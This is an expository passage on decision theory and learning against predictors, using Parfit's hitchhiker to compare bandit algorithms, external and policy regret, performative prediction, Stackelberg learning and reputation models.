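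Perturbation can reach policies that action-value learners cannot settle on. In the example where the second act earns −100(*p* − 1/2)² and the first earns 1 more, the policy value rises until *p* reaches 0.505 and then falls, so a learner that follows the true slope stops at 0.505, the best policy.

A learner that makes small perturbations can still end up with a poor policy. In the earlier example, an agent earns 2 if it and its opponent both pick *a*, and 1 if both pick *b*, and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities. If the agent picks *a* with probability *p*, the policy value is 2*p*² + (1 − *p*)². This value falls as *p* increases to 1/3 and rises after that, so a learner that starts at 0.2 and takes small steps ends up always picking *b*. A learner that tries the whole policies "always *a*" and "always *b*" immediately finds that "always *a*" is better.

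A policy evaluation network is a neural network that takes a description of a policy, such as its responses to a set of test situations, and predicts the average reward of following it. The learner trains the network on the results of policies it has already tried, searches for a policy with a higher predicted reward, tries that policy, and adds the result to the training data.

For the hitchhiker, a quadratic curve can replace the network. If he has tried *p* = 0, 0.5 and 1 and knows their averages of −100, −50.25 and −1, the curve through those three points is exactly *V*(*p*), so he knows the value of every other policy without trying it.

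The method can go badly wrong when the driver responds abruptly. If the driver carries only people who pay at least half the time, the same three policies average −100, −0.5 and −1. The quadratic through these points peaks near *p* = 0.75, with a predicted reward of almost +12, although no outcome in this problem is better than 0. Trying that policy would expose the error, since it earns about −0.75. Perturbation uses only observed rewards, so it makes no such predictions, but it needs fresh trials at every step.

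### Agents in environments that simulate them

Alexander and colleagues ran standard algorithms in their environment with the tempting button, where always pushing averages −0.5 and never pushing averages 0.5. They gave each algorithm 100,000 steps and repeated the test with five random seeds.

| Algorithm | Kind of learner | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Action values in a table | −0.449 |
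| DQN | Action values from a neural network | −0.467 |
| A2C | Policy gradient with estimated values | −0.498 |
| PPO | Policy gradient with limited changes per update | −0.242 |

An agent that tossed a coin whenever it saw the button would have averaged 0, so all four did worse than chance. PPO did best, but it scored the same as an agent that pushes about 74% of the time. Both policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly and still did not solve the problem, as the calculation for the hitchhiker would suggest. A learner that tried always pushing and never pushing as whole policies would see the difference within a few dozen rounds of each.

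In another experiment, Alexander and colleagues changed the agent to cope better with being simulated. Their "reality check" makes the agent compare its history with what it would have done. If the history contains an act it would not have taken, the agent repeats its first act from then on. This never happens in real play, because a real history contains only the agent's own choices, so the change affects only what a simulated copy does in situations the agent could never reach.

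The test of this idea was a game in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. At each step the agent also makes a second choice, and it loses reward if this choice differs from what a copy of it would choose had all its past rewards been zero. The copy soon finds actions in its history that it would not have taken, and if it has the reality check, it then makes the same choice at every step. From then on, the real agent avoids the penalty by repeating that choice, which an ordinary learning method can easily discover.

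Alexander and colleagues ran DQN and PPO with and without the reality check for 10,000 episodes each, using ten random seeds. The reality check significantly improved both algorithms, and did so again in a second version where the agent had to match a copy with half its learning rate.

The reality check made the copy's behaviour simple enough for the agents in these tests to cope with, but they learned nothing new about being simulated. The check would not help with the tempting button or Parfit's hitchhiker, because in both cases the environment changes only the latest observation. The agent really took every earlier action in that history, so the copy does not freeze.

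### Agents that predict themselves

The law of effect favours whatever has worked in the past. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that this suits a stable world but not one in which other agents are also learning. It proposes an agent that predicts both its own acts and its observations, and updates its beliefs on both. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe" that includes the agent, so its choices can be evidence about other agents that resemble it.

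An example in the paper shows how two such agents can learn to cooperate. They play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round. Both earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. The agents are identical, but neither knows this. Each assigns prior probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same range of policies.

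If the other agent is a copy, cooperating means that the other cooperates too, so it earns 1 more than defecting. If the other is independent, defecting earns 1 more whatever the other does. An agent therefore cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

The evidence comes from how often their acts match. Copies always match, while independent policies match only by coincidence. Let *m*ₖ be the prior probability that a policy from the range defects in each of the first *k* rounds against an opponent who does the same. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the agent considers a copy more likely than not if

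α > *m*ₖ / (1 + *m*ₖ).

For instance, suppose 5% of the policies always defect, and in each round half of the others still defecting switch to cooperation. An agent with α = 0.1 defects for four rounds and cooperates from then on. An agent with α below about 0.048 defects forever, because however long both agents defect, the other could still independently be one of the 5%.

The agents can learn about their similarity without having to try cooperating first, but whether they ever cooperate depends on their priors. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues for a high α because a universe with two identical agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents.

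More generally, the paper proves that the agents' predictions converge on the truth if their priors give some weight to the universe they are in. This condition is hard to meet because that universe contains the agents and their priors. The paper constructs an idealised predictor that meets it. Even then, the agents can keep false beliefs about acts they never take, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

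Self-prediction alone would not make the hitchhiker pay, because these agents choose the way Everitt and colleagues' action-evidential agent does and treat the ride as settled once they are in town.

### Cooperation between sequence models

Weis and colleagues tested related ideas on neural networks that process a whole sequence of past moves. The agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, with the same rewards as in the Kimi K2.6 experiment, where mutual cooperation earns each player 1. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents that remembered only the last round. Five random numbers set each simple opponent's chance of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. No one told the learners which kind of opponent they faced.

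Weis and colleagues used two learning methods, A2C and predictive policy improvement. Predictive policy improvement first trained a network on 200,000 games between simple opponents to predict moves and rewards. To choose a move, the agent used this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and made moves with higher predicted rewards more likely. The agent then played more games and retrained the network on all the data, for 30 phases in total.

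Both methods converged to cooperation across ten random seeds. When the learners played only against each other, or knew from the start whom they were facing, they ended in mutual defection. Weis and colleagues conclude that the learners cooperate because they have to work out whom they are facing during the game.

They explain this in stages. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to identify each one and adapt to it within a game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, exploiting its willingness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. The extorting agent earned about 0.9 a round with predictive policy improvement and about 1.25 with A2C. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. With A2C this stage was unstable, and some runs later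 returned to mutual defection.

A2C could learn to cooperate here, despite doing so badly with the tempting button, because the opponent responds to moves it has seen. If an agent cooperates in round 10, its opponent may treat it better in round 11. The usual policy-gradient estimate counts the resulting reward because it comes later in the same game. The hitchhiker's driver remembers nothing, so cooperating brings no such later reward.

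## How far bandit theory applies

Bandit theory studies how to choose among options by their average rewards, and it has produced algorithms with proven guarantees. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The guarantees require assumptions about the machines, and a predictor violates several of those assumptions. Whether the hitchhiker can still use the theory depends on what he treats as a machine and how he measures success.

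### The multi-armed bandit

In the standard problem, a learner faces a fixed set of arms and pulls one in each round. Each arm has a fixed average reward that the learner doesn't know. After each pull, the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. The arms are independent, so the learner learns nothing about the others by pulling one. An arm's average does not depend on how often or how predictably the learner pulls it. The two bakeries meet all these conditions.

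Regret is the total reward a learner loses by not always pulling the best arm. The man who goes to the worse bakery one morning in twenty has an expected regret of 50 points after 1,000 mornings and 500 after 10,000. A good algorithm has sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. Theorists call such an algorithm "no-regret", even though its total regret may keep growing.

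Upper-confidence algorithms add a bonus to each arm's average and pull the arm with the highest total. With scores out of ten, a common bonus on morning *t* for a bakery visited *n* times is 10√(2 ln *t* / *n*). On morning 1,000, a bakery with 100 visits gets a bonus of 3.7 points and one with 400 visits gets 1.9. A neglected arm's bonus grows slowly until the learner tries that arm again.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson described in 1933, chooses arms by random draws instead. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. As the learner gathers evidence, the distributions narrow and it rarely pulls a worse arm.

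For independent arms with bounded rewards, standard versions of both methods have expected regret that grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it is about twice as large after a million rounds as after a thousand.

### What a predictor changes

Suppose the hitchhiker treats paying and refusing in town as two arms, and the driver foresees every act. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm normally begins by trying each arm once. After the hitchhiker pays on his first visit, he is due to refuse on the next, so the driver leaves him in the desert. The algorithm doesn't move on until it has a result from refusing, which he can get only in town, so he never reaches town again.

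Thompson sampling does better here only because it draws afresh each day. Suppose the man has learned that paying earns −1 and believes that refusing is equally likely to earn anything from −100 to 0. His draw for refusing exceeds −1 one day in a hundred, and on those days the driver leaves him behind. He averages −1.99. Refusing never happens, so his belief about it never narrows and he keeps losing 0.99 a day compared with always paying. If he had started out believing that refusing earns between −2 and 0, he would average −50.5. The guarantee of logarithmic regret fails in both cases because he can't pull one of the arms.

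If the driver can see only the hitchhiker's probability of paying, the hitchhiker can try both arms, paying and refusing, when he reaches town. A bandit algorithm therefore learns to refuse, like the other learners that value single acts. Its regret includes only the outcomes in town and omits the nights when the driver leaves him in the desert.

He can include those nights by counting the reward for the whole round, but then an arm's average depends on how often he pulls it. If he pays with probability *p*, his average reward is −100(1 − *p*) when he means to refuse and −100(1 − *p*) − *p* when he means to pay. Refusing therefore averages −1 if he pays 99% of the time and −99 if he pays 1% of the time.

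Treating whole policies as arms restores the standard bandit problem, provided the driver remembers nothing. Each policy then has a fixed average reward, which is why two trials were enough with a perfect driver. The man must choose his policy before the driver reads him, as he did when he chose by tossing a coin.

### External regret and policy regret

The hitchhiker also needs a suitable measure of success. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that the usual measure, external regret, loses much of its meaning when an opponent adapts to the learner. External regret compares the learner with the best fixed choice, but it assumes the opponent would have responded to that choice just as it did to the learner's actual choices. They propose policy regret, which accounts for how the opponent would have responded to the fixed choice.

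The hitchhiker's results over 1,000 rounds with a perfect driver show how much this matters:

| | Always refuse | Always pay |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | −100,000 | −1,000 |
| Best total with the rides held as they were | −100,000 | 0 |
| External regret | 0 | 1,000 |
| Best total with the driver responding | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Policy regret | 99,000 | 0 |

The man who always refuses to pay spends every night in the desert, but he has no external regret because being willing to pay would not help him once the driver has left. The man who always pays has external regret of 1,000 because he could have kept his money on every ride. The two measures rank the men in opposite orders.

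No mixture of the two policies does well on both measures. If the man pays on *k* of the 1,000 days, his external regret is *k* and his policy regret is 99(1,000 − *k*). His external regret stays sublinear over a long run only if the share of days on which he pays shrinks toward zero.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe the same failing in general terms, as an algorithm "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". If the opponent responds to a particular action by imposing the maximum loss on whatever the learner does next, the algorithm can keep its regret low by repeating that action.

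The table treats the ride as fixed when the man's choice changes. One could instead include the driver's prediction in the reward, so that planning to pay earns −1 and planning to refuse earns −100. The reward would then depend only on the current choice, so external and policy regret would coincide, and always refusing would have a regret of 99,000 on both measures. A low regret figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was held fixed in calculating it.

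Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that the two measures can conflict in this way even when the opponent remembers only two rounds. In their example, a player earns 1/2 for repeating an act it has just taken twice and 1 for switching. If its previous two acts differed, it earns nothing whatever it does. The best strategy is never to switch, but a player who follows it could have earned an extra 1/2 by switching in almost any single round, so its external regret is linear. Every sequence of acts with sublinear external regret has linear policy regret. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, found a similar conflict when people adjust their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier.

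Arora, Dinitz and colleagues consider such cases unlikely when the opponent is pursuing its own interests. They prove that if both players use no-regret algorithms that respond only slightly to the last few rounds, both also have sublinear policy regret. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't meet this condition, because he changes his response completely as soon as the hitchhiker changes his policy. Policy regret in this result also measures only what would have happened if the player had changed its most recent acts, so it can miss a response that builds up slowly.

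### How memory limits what a learner can achieve

Policy regret is the better measure for the hitchhiker, but no algorithm can keep it low against every opponent. The proof by Arora, Dekel and Tewari uses an opponent that remembers only the learner's first act. The opponent picks one of the learner's possible acts in advance. If the learner takes that act first, it suffers the maximum loss in every later round, and otherwise it suffers none. With two possible acts, the learner takes one of them first with probability at least 1/2, so against some opponent of this kind its expected loss in each later round is at least half the maximum. The learner's external regret is still zero, because nothing it does after the first round affects its losses.

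A driver who never forgives a first refusal is one such opponent. The man could avoid the penalty by paying on the first day, but then an odder driver, who never forgives a first payment, would penalize him. He cannot protect himself against both if he doesn't know which driver he faces.

Their other example concerns EXP3, a bandit algorithm that keeps a probability for each arm and has sublinear external regret even against an adaptive opponent. The opponent repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. EXP3 drifts toward choosing all arms equally often, and its total loss grows linearly, while a player who always chose the same arm would have had only a sublinear loss.

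If the opponent's memory is bounded, the learner can repeat each choice until the opponent has forgotten everything else. Arora, Dekel and Tewari divide the *T* rounds into batches of length τ. The learner makes one choice per batch, and the underlying algorithm sees only the batch's average loss. If the opponent remembers *m* rounds, at most the first *m* rounds of each batch still reflect the previous choice. With losses between 0 and 1, policy regret is at most

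τ*R*(*T*/τ) + *mT*/τ + τ,

where *R* is the algorithm's external regret over the *T*/τ batches and τ must be greater than *m*. For EXP3, *R* grows as the square root of the number of batches, so the first term grows as √(τ*T*). Longer batches raise this term and lower *mT*/τ. If τ grows as *T*^(1/3), both terms grow as *T*^(2/3).

This method fits the case where the driver reads the man's policy once a month, because the driver's response depends only on the last 30 days. The 20-day trials that misled the man were too short for this method. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues report that later work proved a matching lower bound, so no bandit algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than *T*^(2/3) in general. Ignoring constants, regret after a million rounds is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for an algorithm whose regret grows as √*T*.

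Work from 2026 has refined these conditions. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the opponent responds to the learner's last *m* policies, including the current one. The standard driver, who reads today's policy and then forgets it, is the case *m* = 1. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) compares the learner with strategies that can change over time and respond to what has happened, as long as they behave similarly after similar histories. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the opponent remember everything but limits the total size of its reactions. A driver who based his decision on what the man did yesterday could easily exceed that limit, since each change in the man's conduct could determine whether he spends a night in the desert.

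### Performative prediction

A similar problem arises in machine learning when a forecast changes what it forecasts. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this with a map from each model θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from using that model. A model's performative risk is its average loss on data from D(θ).

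Performative prediction has two kinds of solution. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it brings about, so retraining it on those data gives the same model back. A stable model therefore corresponds to a ratifiable policy, and an optimal model corresponds to a policy with the highest policy value.

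In one of their examples, a forecaster predicts a coin toss from a feature that is either +1 or −1. When the feature is +1, the chance of heads is 1/2 + μ + εθ and the forecast is 1/2 + θ. When it is −1, the plus signs become minus signs. Forecasting heads more confidently makes heads more likely. Under squared loss, the stable forecast has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable θ is 0.25 and the optimal θ is 0.33. The optimal forecaster exaggerates slightly because this makes the coin more predictable.

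Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if similar models bring about similar data and the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some minimum amount everywhere. The hitchhiker's loss fails the second condition. If θ is his probability of paying, he loses θ on average when he gets a ride and 100 when he doesn't, so for a given outcome the loss is a straight line in θ. Whenever he has some chance of a ride, lowering θ appears to reduce his expected loss. The only stable policy is never to pay, which has the highest performative risk.

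A strongly convex loss doesn't always prevent this. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model under such a loss can have the highest performative risk, by an arbitrarily large margin. In some of these problems, repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge to that worst model.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that an algorithm with no external regret produces a stable mixture of models. The mixture picks at random one of the models that the algorithm produced over *T* rounds. It is stable in the sense that no single model does better on the resulting data, apart from an error of at most the regret divided by *T*. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond to the models, so it covers abrupt responses. In an extension, the data can depend on every model used so far.

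The hitchhiker's problem meets the conditions of this theorem, and the result is bad for him. With a driver who reads probabilities, the mixture has an average loss of θ² + 100(1 − θ), while always refusing would have given an average loss of 100(1 − θ) on the same rides. By the theorem, the average of θ² is therefore at most the regret divided by *T*, which approaches zero, so any algorithm with no external regret ends up refusing almost always.

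Gradient descent with the step sizes in Farina and Perdomo's paper does so at once. If the man starts by always paying, the first ride lowers his probability of paying from 1 to 0, and nothing raises it again. They acknowledge that stable solutions can be the worst ones, and leave open which kinds of response would make stable solutions optimal.

### Using what each response reveals

In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) aim for optimal models instead. Their performative regret compares each model's performative risk with the lowest possible, so for a driver who remembers nothing it amounts to policy regret. They treat every model as an arm. An ordinary bandit learner would see only how well its chosen model performed, but this learner also sees the data and knows the loss function, so it can calculate how any other model would have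 done on the same data. If a small change in the model can change the data only slightly, the result cannot be far from that other model's true risk.

The hitchhiker can use this method with a probability-reading driver. Suppose he knows the three rewards, and knows that changing his probability of paying changes the chance of a ride by at most the same amount. He pays with probability 0.5 for a long time and gets a ride half the time. If the chance of a ride stayed at 0.5, paying with probability 0.6 would average −50.3. The chance could rise to at most 0.6, so the true average is at most −40.36. He then tries always paying and averages −1, so he can rule out 0.6 without trying it.

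The same calculation rules out every probability of paying between about 0.01 and 1. A trial of always refusing, which averages −100, rules out the lower probabilities. Apart from sampling error, three trials are therefore enough to compare infinitely many policies. The quadratic curve that the man fitted to the same three trials earlier could badly mislead him. Here he instead assumes a limit on how sharply the driver responds to his policy, but that assumption can also be false. It fails if the driver carries only people who pay at least half the time, because a tiny change in the man's policy can then decide whether he gets a ride.

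If a policy is described by *d* numbers, the regret bound of Jagadeesan and colleagues grows at worst as *T*^((*d*+1)/(*d*+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For the hitchhiker, *d* is 1 and the rate is *T*^(2/3). For a policy with ten separate probabilities, the rate could be *T*^(11/12), which is barely sublinear. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes in a survey of the field that stronger assumptions about the form of the response can improve the bound.

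The method does not directly apply to an act-reading driver. Whether this driver offers a ride depends on the result of each draw, so the man can't work out how another policy would have done by assuming the same rides. He would have to treat each policy as an ordinary arm and learn only from its total reward.

### Learning what to commit to

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses the best response to it. The hitchhiker resembles the leader, and the driver resembles a follower who wants the payment but dislikes the detour. If the detour costs the driver 30% of the payment, he gives a ride to anyone whose probability of paying is at least 0.3. The standard driver behaves differently, but a group of such followers with different detour costs can reproduce his behavior. If a driver's detour cost is equally likely to be any fraction of the payment, a hitchhiker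 who pays with probability *p* gets a ride with probability *p*.

Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, study a leader who knows nothing about the followers' preferences. A new follower arrives in each round, drawn at random from several types. Regret compares the leader's total payoff with what the best commitment would have earned if the followers had responded to it, so this too is a form of policy regret.

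A leader who sees only the followers' actions can provably learn almost nothing for a very long time. In the hard cases, only a tiny region of commitments leads the followers to do anything useful, and every commitment outside it produces the same response. The regret can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the followers' payoffs, and with 32-bit numbers it is on the order of 2⁶⁴.

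If the leader also learns each follower's type, regret grows only as about √*T*. In each stage, the algorithm estimates how common the types are and finds out how the common types respond to different commitments. It then discards clearly inferior commitments and halves the error tolerance for the next stage.

The hitchhiker sees only whether he gets a ride, so the √*T* guarantee does not cover him. But the hard cases don't apply to him either. Any driver who would carry him under some policy would also carry him if he always paid, so he never has to search for a hidden region. With a single self-interested driver, he can find the lowest acceptable probability of paying by repeatedly halving the range. He tries 0.5, then 0.25 if he got a ride or 0.75 if he did not. After ten trials he knows that probability to within about a thousandth.

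These results usually assume that followers are short-sighted. In *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), for instance, followers consider only the leader's current policy, as the standard driver does. A driver who expected to meet the man again might turn him down to make him pay more often. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that a leader can still gain by learning about a fully strategic follower, contrary to what a well-known result on pricing had suggested. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that a leader cannot in general learn to steer a follower that is a no-regret learner to the outcome of the best commitment without further assumptions about the follower's algorithm.

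All of this work assumes that the leader carries out the policy it announced, but the hitchhiker may not do so once he is in town.

### When low regret requires low reward

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use a version of Newcomb's problem to argue against regret minimisation as a standard of rationality. The agent takes one box with probability *p*. One-boxing earns 1/4 + *p*/2 on average, and two-boxing earns *p*/4 more. The agent's average reward is

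1/4 + *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*p*/4,

which rises from 1/4 for an agent that always takes both boxes to 3/4 for one that always takes one. Its regret is the gap between this reward and the reward for two-boxing at the same *p*. This gap is *p*²/4, so it also rises with *p*. The agent minimises its regret by always taking both boxes, and thereby earns the least it can.

They also consider a variant in which the two acts always earn the same amount, 1/4 + *p*/2, so every agent has zero regret even though always taking one box is best.

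Policy regret avoids both problems. In the first version it is 3/4 minus the agent's average reward, so it is zero for an agent that always takes one box. But Oesterheld and colleagues object more broadly to theories that rely on the rewards of acts the agent did not take. In a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option gives a reward of 1/2 and the other gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's program chooses the first. A deterministic agent has external regret of 1/2 in every round, whichever option it takes. An agent could reduce its regret by randomising in a way the other side cannot predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think a theory of rational choice should depend on that being possible.

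Their alternative is bounded inductive rationality, which uses only rewards the agent has actually received. The agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. The agent makes its own choice and estimate. It must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must follow its recommendation again and again, and the rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

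Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one that has lost all its money can eventually bid again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

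This works for the hitchhiker if he chooses a plan for the whole round and the driver predicts it perfectly. Suppose the rewards are rescaled so that being left in the desert earns 0, paying after the ride earns 0.99 and refusing to pay after the ride earns 1. Paying always earns 0.99, so the agent can reject the hypothesis "pay, and earn 0.99" only finitely often. Its estimates must then stay at 0.99 or higher, and its average reward must match them, which requires paying in almost every round.

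The hypothesis "refuse, and earn 1" fails every test, and each failure costs it nearly all its money. If its allowance in round *t* is 1/*t*, the round number of each test is about 2.7 times that of the previous one, so the hypothesis causes only about 14 nights in the desert in a million rounds.

The criterion doesn't help if the man chooses only once he is in town. It requires the agent to do well in the decision it currently faces, whatever the effect on later decisions. A man who would always refuse never reaches town, so he never faces a decision and never has to test the hypothesis that recommends paying. He can therefore meet both conditions even though he spends every night in the desert.

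The criterion also does not always determine what agents do when they meet each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two agents that satisfy it can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though each cares only about the current round, but they can also learn to defect.

### What carries over

| From bandit theory | With a predictor |
|---|---|
| Upper-confidence and Thompson sampling | They work if the arms are whole policies and a driver without memory reads the policy selected. They can fail if the arms are acts in town. |
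| Low external regret | For the hitchhiker it requires refusing almost always. |
| Low policy regret | It is achievable if the opponent's memory is bounded, but not against every opponent with unbounded memory. |
| Judging untried options from similar ones | It works if the driver's response changes gradually and the man knows a limit on how fast. |
| Testing every promising option repeatedly | It works if the man chooses a plan for the whole round. A perfect act-reading driver prevents tests of refusing in town. |

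## Drivers who judge by the record

A record-reading driver knows only what the man did on earlier rides. The harshest driver of this kind stops giving the man rides after the first time he refuses to pay. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no learner can protect itself against every opponent that never forgives, but the problem is much easier for a man who already knows this driver's rule.

### The price of one refusal

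Let γ now be the weight the man gives to the next round relative to this one. If he always pays, his discounted total is −1/(1 − γ). If he refuses this round, he gets 0 now and −100 in every later round, for a discounted total of −100γ/(1 − γ). Paying is better when γ is above 0.01.

The threshold is low because refusing saves 1 point once but loses 99 points in every later round. γ can also represent the chance of another round. Even a hitchhiker who is 98% sure he will never need another ride does better to pay.

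A learner that values single acts can learn that paying this driver is better, provided its state shows whether the driver has barred it. With γ at 0.9, paying is worth −10 and refusing is worth −900. The act of refusing itself causes the loss, unlike with a driver who reads the learner's probability of paying.

The man still has to discover this, and trying a single refusal is enough to ruin him. If he refuses on 1% of his rides, his first refusal comes on the 100th ride on average and has an even chance of coming within the first 69. He then knows the consequences of refusing, but he will never be in town again to use that knowledge. With γ = 0.99, his discounted total is about −5,025, compared with −100 for a man who always pays.

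A forgiving driver limits how much a man loses while learning. Suppose the driver leaves him behind for ten rounds after each refusal to pay and then starts afresh. A man who keeps refusing on 1% of rides averages about −10 a round, and he can raise this close to −1 by experimenting less once he has seen the penalty a few times.

Other rules make occasional refusal the best policy. If the driver carries anyone who paid on at least two of their last three rides, the man can pay twice, refuse once and repeat, for an average payoff of −0.67.

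### When the man knows which round is last

Suppose the man knows that there will be exactly 1,000 rounds. In the last one he has no further rides to protect, so he refuses to pay. If the driver only checks the record, the man still pays in round 999, because refusing would lose him the ride in round 1,000. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so he pays in all of the first 999.

The incentive to pay disappears if the driver can also think ahead. He expects the man not to pay in round 1,000, so he will not stop in that round whatever the man has done before. The man then gains nothing by paying in round 999, and the driver, foreseeing this, does not stop in that round either. The same reasoning applies to round 998 and every earlier round, so the driver never stops and the man is left in the desert all 1,000 times.

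Drivers could reach the same result more slowly by learning. If they kept records of many men, sorted by round, they would notice that men never pay in round 1,000 and would stop offering that ride. Later men would then start refusing to pay in round 999, and drivers would eventually notice that too.

Game theorists know this argument from the chain-store paradox, in which a shop with branches in many towns has no reason to fight a competitor in the last town, and therefore no reason to fight in any earlier town. Lecture slides from MIT use the paradox as the starting point for the theory of reputation. The backward reasoning can start only from a round that both sides know to be the last.

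### The folk theorem

Under the folk theorem, if players meet repeatedly and are patient enough, any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the worst payoff the others can force on him. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) extends the theorem to games in which some players stay throughout and others play only once. The one-time players don't care about later rounds, so in equilibrium each does what is best for himself in the round he plays.

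Their opening example has the same order of moves as the hitchhiker's problem. A newcomer cooperates or cheats, and then a lasting player responds. If the lasting player is patient, everyone can keep cooperating as long as everyone has cooperated before. The newcomer cooperates because the lasting player would punish cheating immediately, and the lasting player cooperates to preserve the arrangement. If the newcomer moves second, or both move at the same time, both cheat every time.

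In the hitchhiker problem, suppose a different driver comes along each day, knows the full record, and stops if he thinks the chance of payment is at least 0.3. A patient man can then average −1 in equilibrium by always paying. He can also average −100 in equilibrium, because if every driver expects a refusal whatever the record shows, the man would gain nothing by paying and so would refuse. Averages in between are possible too, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

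Fudenberg and colleagues also find that the lasting player's best outcome can depend on whether the newcomers see only his acts or can also check how he randomised. If drivers could inspect the man's die after each ride, he could pay with probability 0.3 and average −0.3. If they see only whether he paid, he will mix only when he is indifferent between paying and refusing, so each refusal must lose him as much in later rides as it saves him now. He then does no better than if he paid every time. This disadvantage disappears if he weighs every round equally, without discounting, because drivers can then hold him to the right frequency of payment over the long run.

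### Building a reputation

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) shows that a small doubt about what kind of player someone is can narrow the range of outcomes. One player stays in the game and faces a series of opponents, who each play once and have seen all previous play. They think he may be someone who always takes the action he would most like to commit to. However small that probability is, a sufficiently patient player gets nearly the payoff of commitment, or more, in every Nash equilibrium. Manea's lecture slides, *Reputation* (2016), say this overturns the folk theorem.

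The result applies to games in which both sides move at once, so the hitchhiker's story needs a change to illustrate it. Suppose the man must put his payment in a box by the road before he knows whether today's driver will stop, and later drivers can see whether he did. Each driver starts out believing there is a 1% chance that the man is someone who always pays.

A driver passes by only if he thinks the chance of payment is below 0.3. If the man pays anyway, then by Bayes' rule later drivers' probability that he always pays rises by a factor of more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. After one such night it is above 3%, after two above 11% and after three above 37%, which is enough for every later driver to stop as long as the man keeps paying. He therefore spends at most three nights in the desert, whatever the drivers believe about what an ordinary man would do. With γ at 0.999, his weighted average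 is at least −1.30, and it approaches −1 as he becomes more patient.

In the original problem, the man pays only after a ride and cannot put money in a box. A driver who passes by therefore learns nothing about whether he would have paid. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when the moves are not simultaneous, because different strategies can then look the same to an observer. If the first driver thinks payment too unlikely and passes by, the second driver has no more information than the first, and the man can stay in the desert forever even though no one has seen him refuse.

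### When a lost reputation stays lost

*The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) studies what happens when a bad reputation keeps others from finding out that someone has changed. In each period, a long-run player decides whether to make an effort, at a cost *c*, while a newcomer decides whether to do business with him, which is worth 1 to the long-run player. If the newcomer does business, the next newcomer sees whether the long-run player made an effort. If the newcomer stays away, the next one sees this only with probability π. A few long-run players always make the effort, a few never do, and the rest choose. Let γ be the probability that the long-run player continues for another period.

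Keeping a good name is worth the effort if *c* is below γ. This is the condition found above for the unforgiving driver, since dividing the hitchhiker's rewards by 100 makes a ride worth 1 and the payment 0.01. The condition for regaining a good name is stricter because most of the effort goes unseen: it is worthwhile only if *c* is below γπ/(1 − γ + γπ).

For instance, if γ is 0.9 and π is 0.1, a player will maintain a good name at any cost below 0.9 but will try to regain a lost one only if the cost is below about 0.47. Between these figures, something that happened long ago can leave one player making the effort and earning 1 − *c* per period, while another with the same abilities and preferences makes none and earns 0. Levine proves that this is the only equilibrium in this example for costs above about 0.50, provided that people change type rarely enough.

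As π approaches zero, so does the highest cost at which rebuilding a reputation is worthwhile. The hitchhiker seems to be in the case where π is zero, because nobody can observe a payment he had no chance to make. But unlike Levine's player, he decides whether to pay after he knows that a driver has stopped, so he never wastes a payment on a driver who has passed him by.

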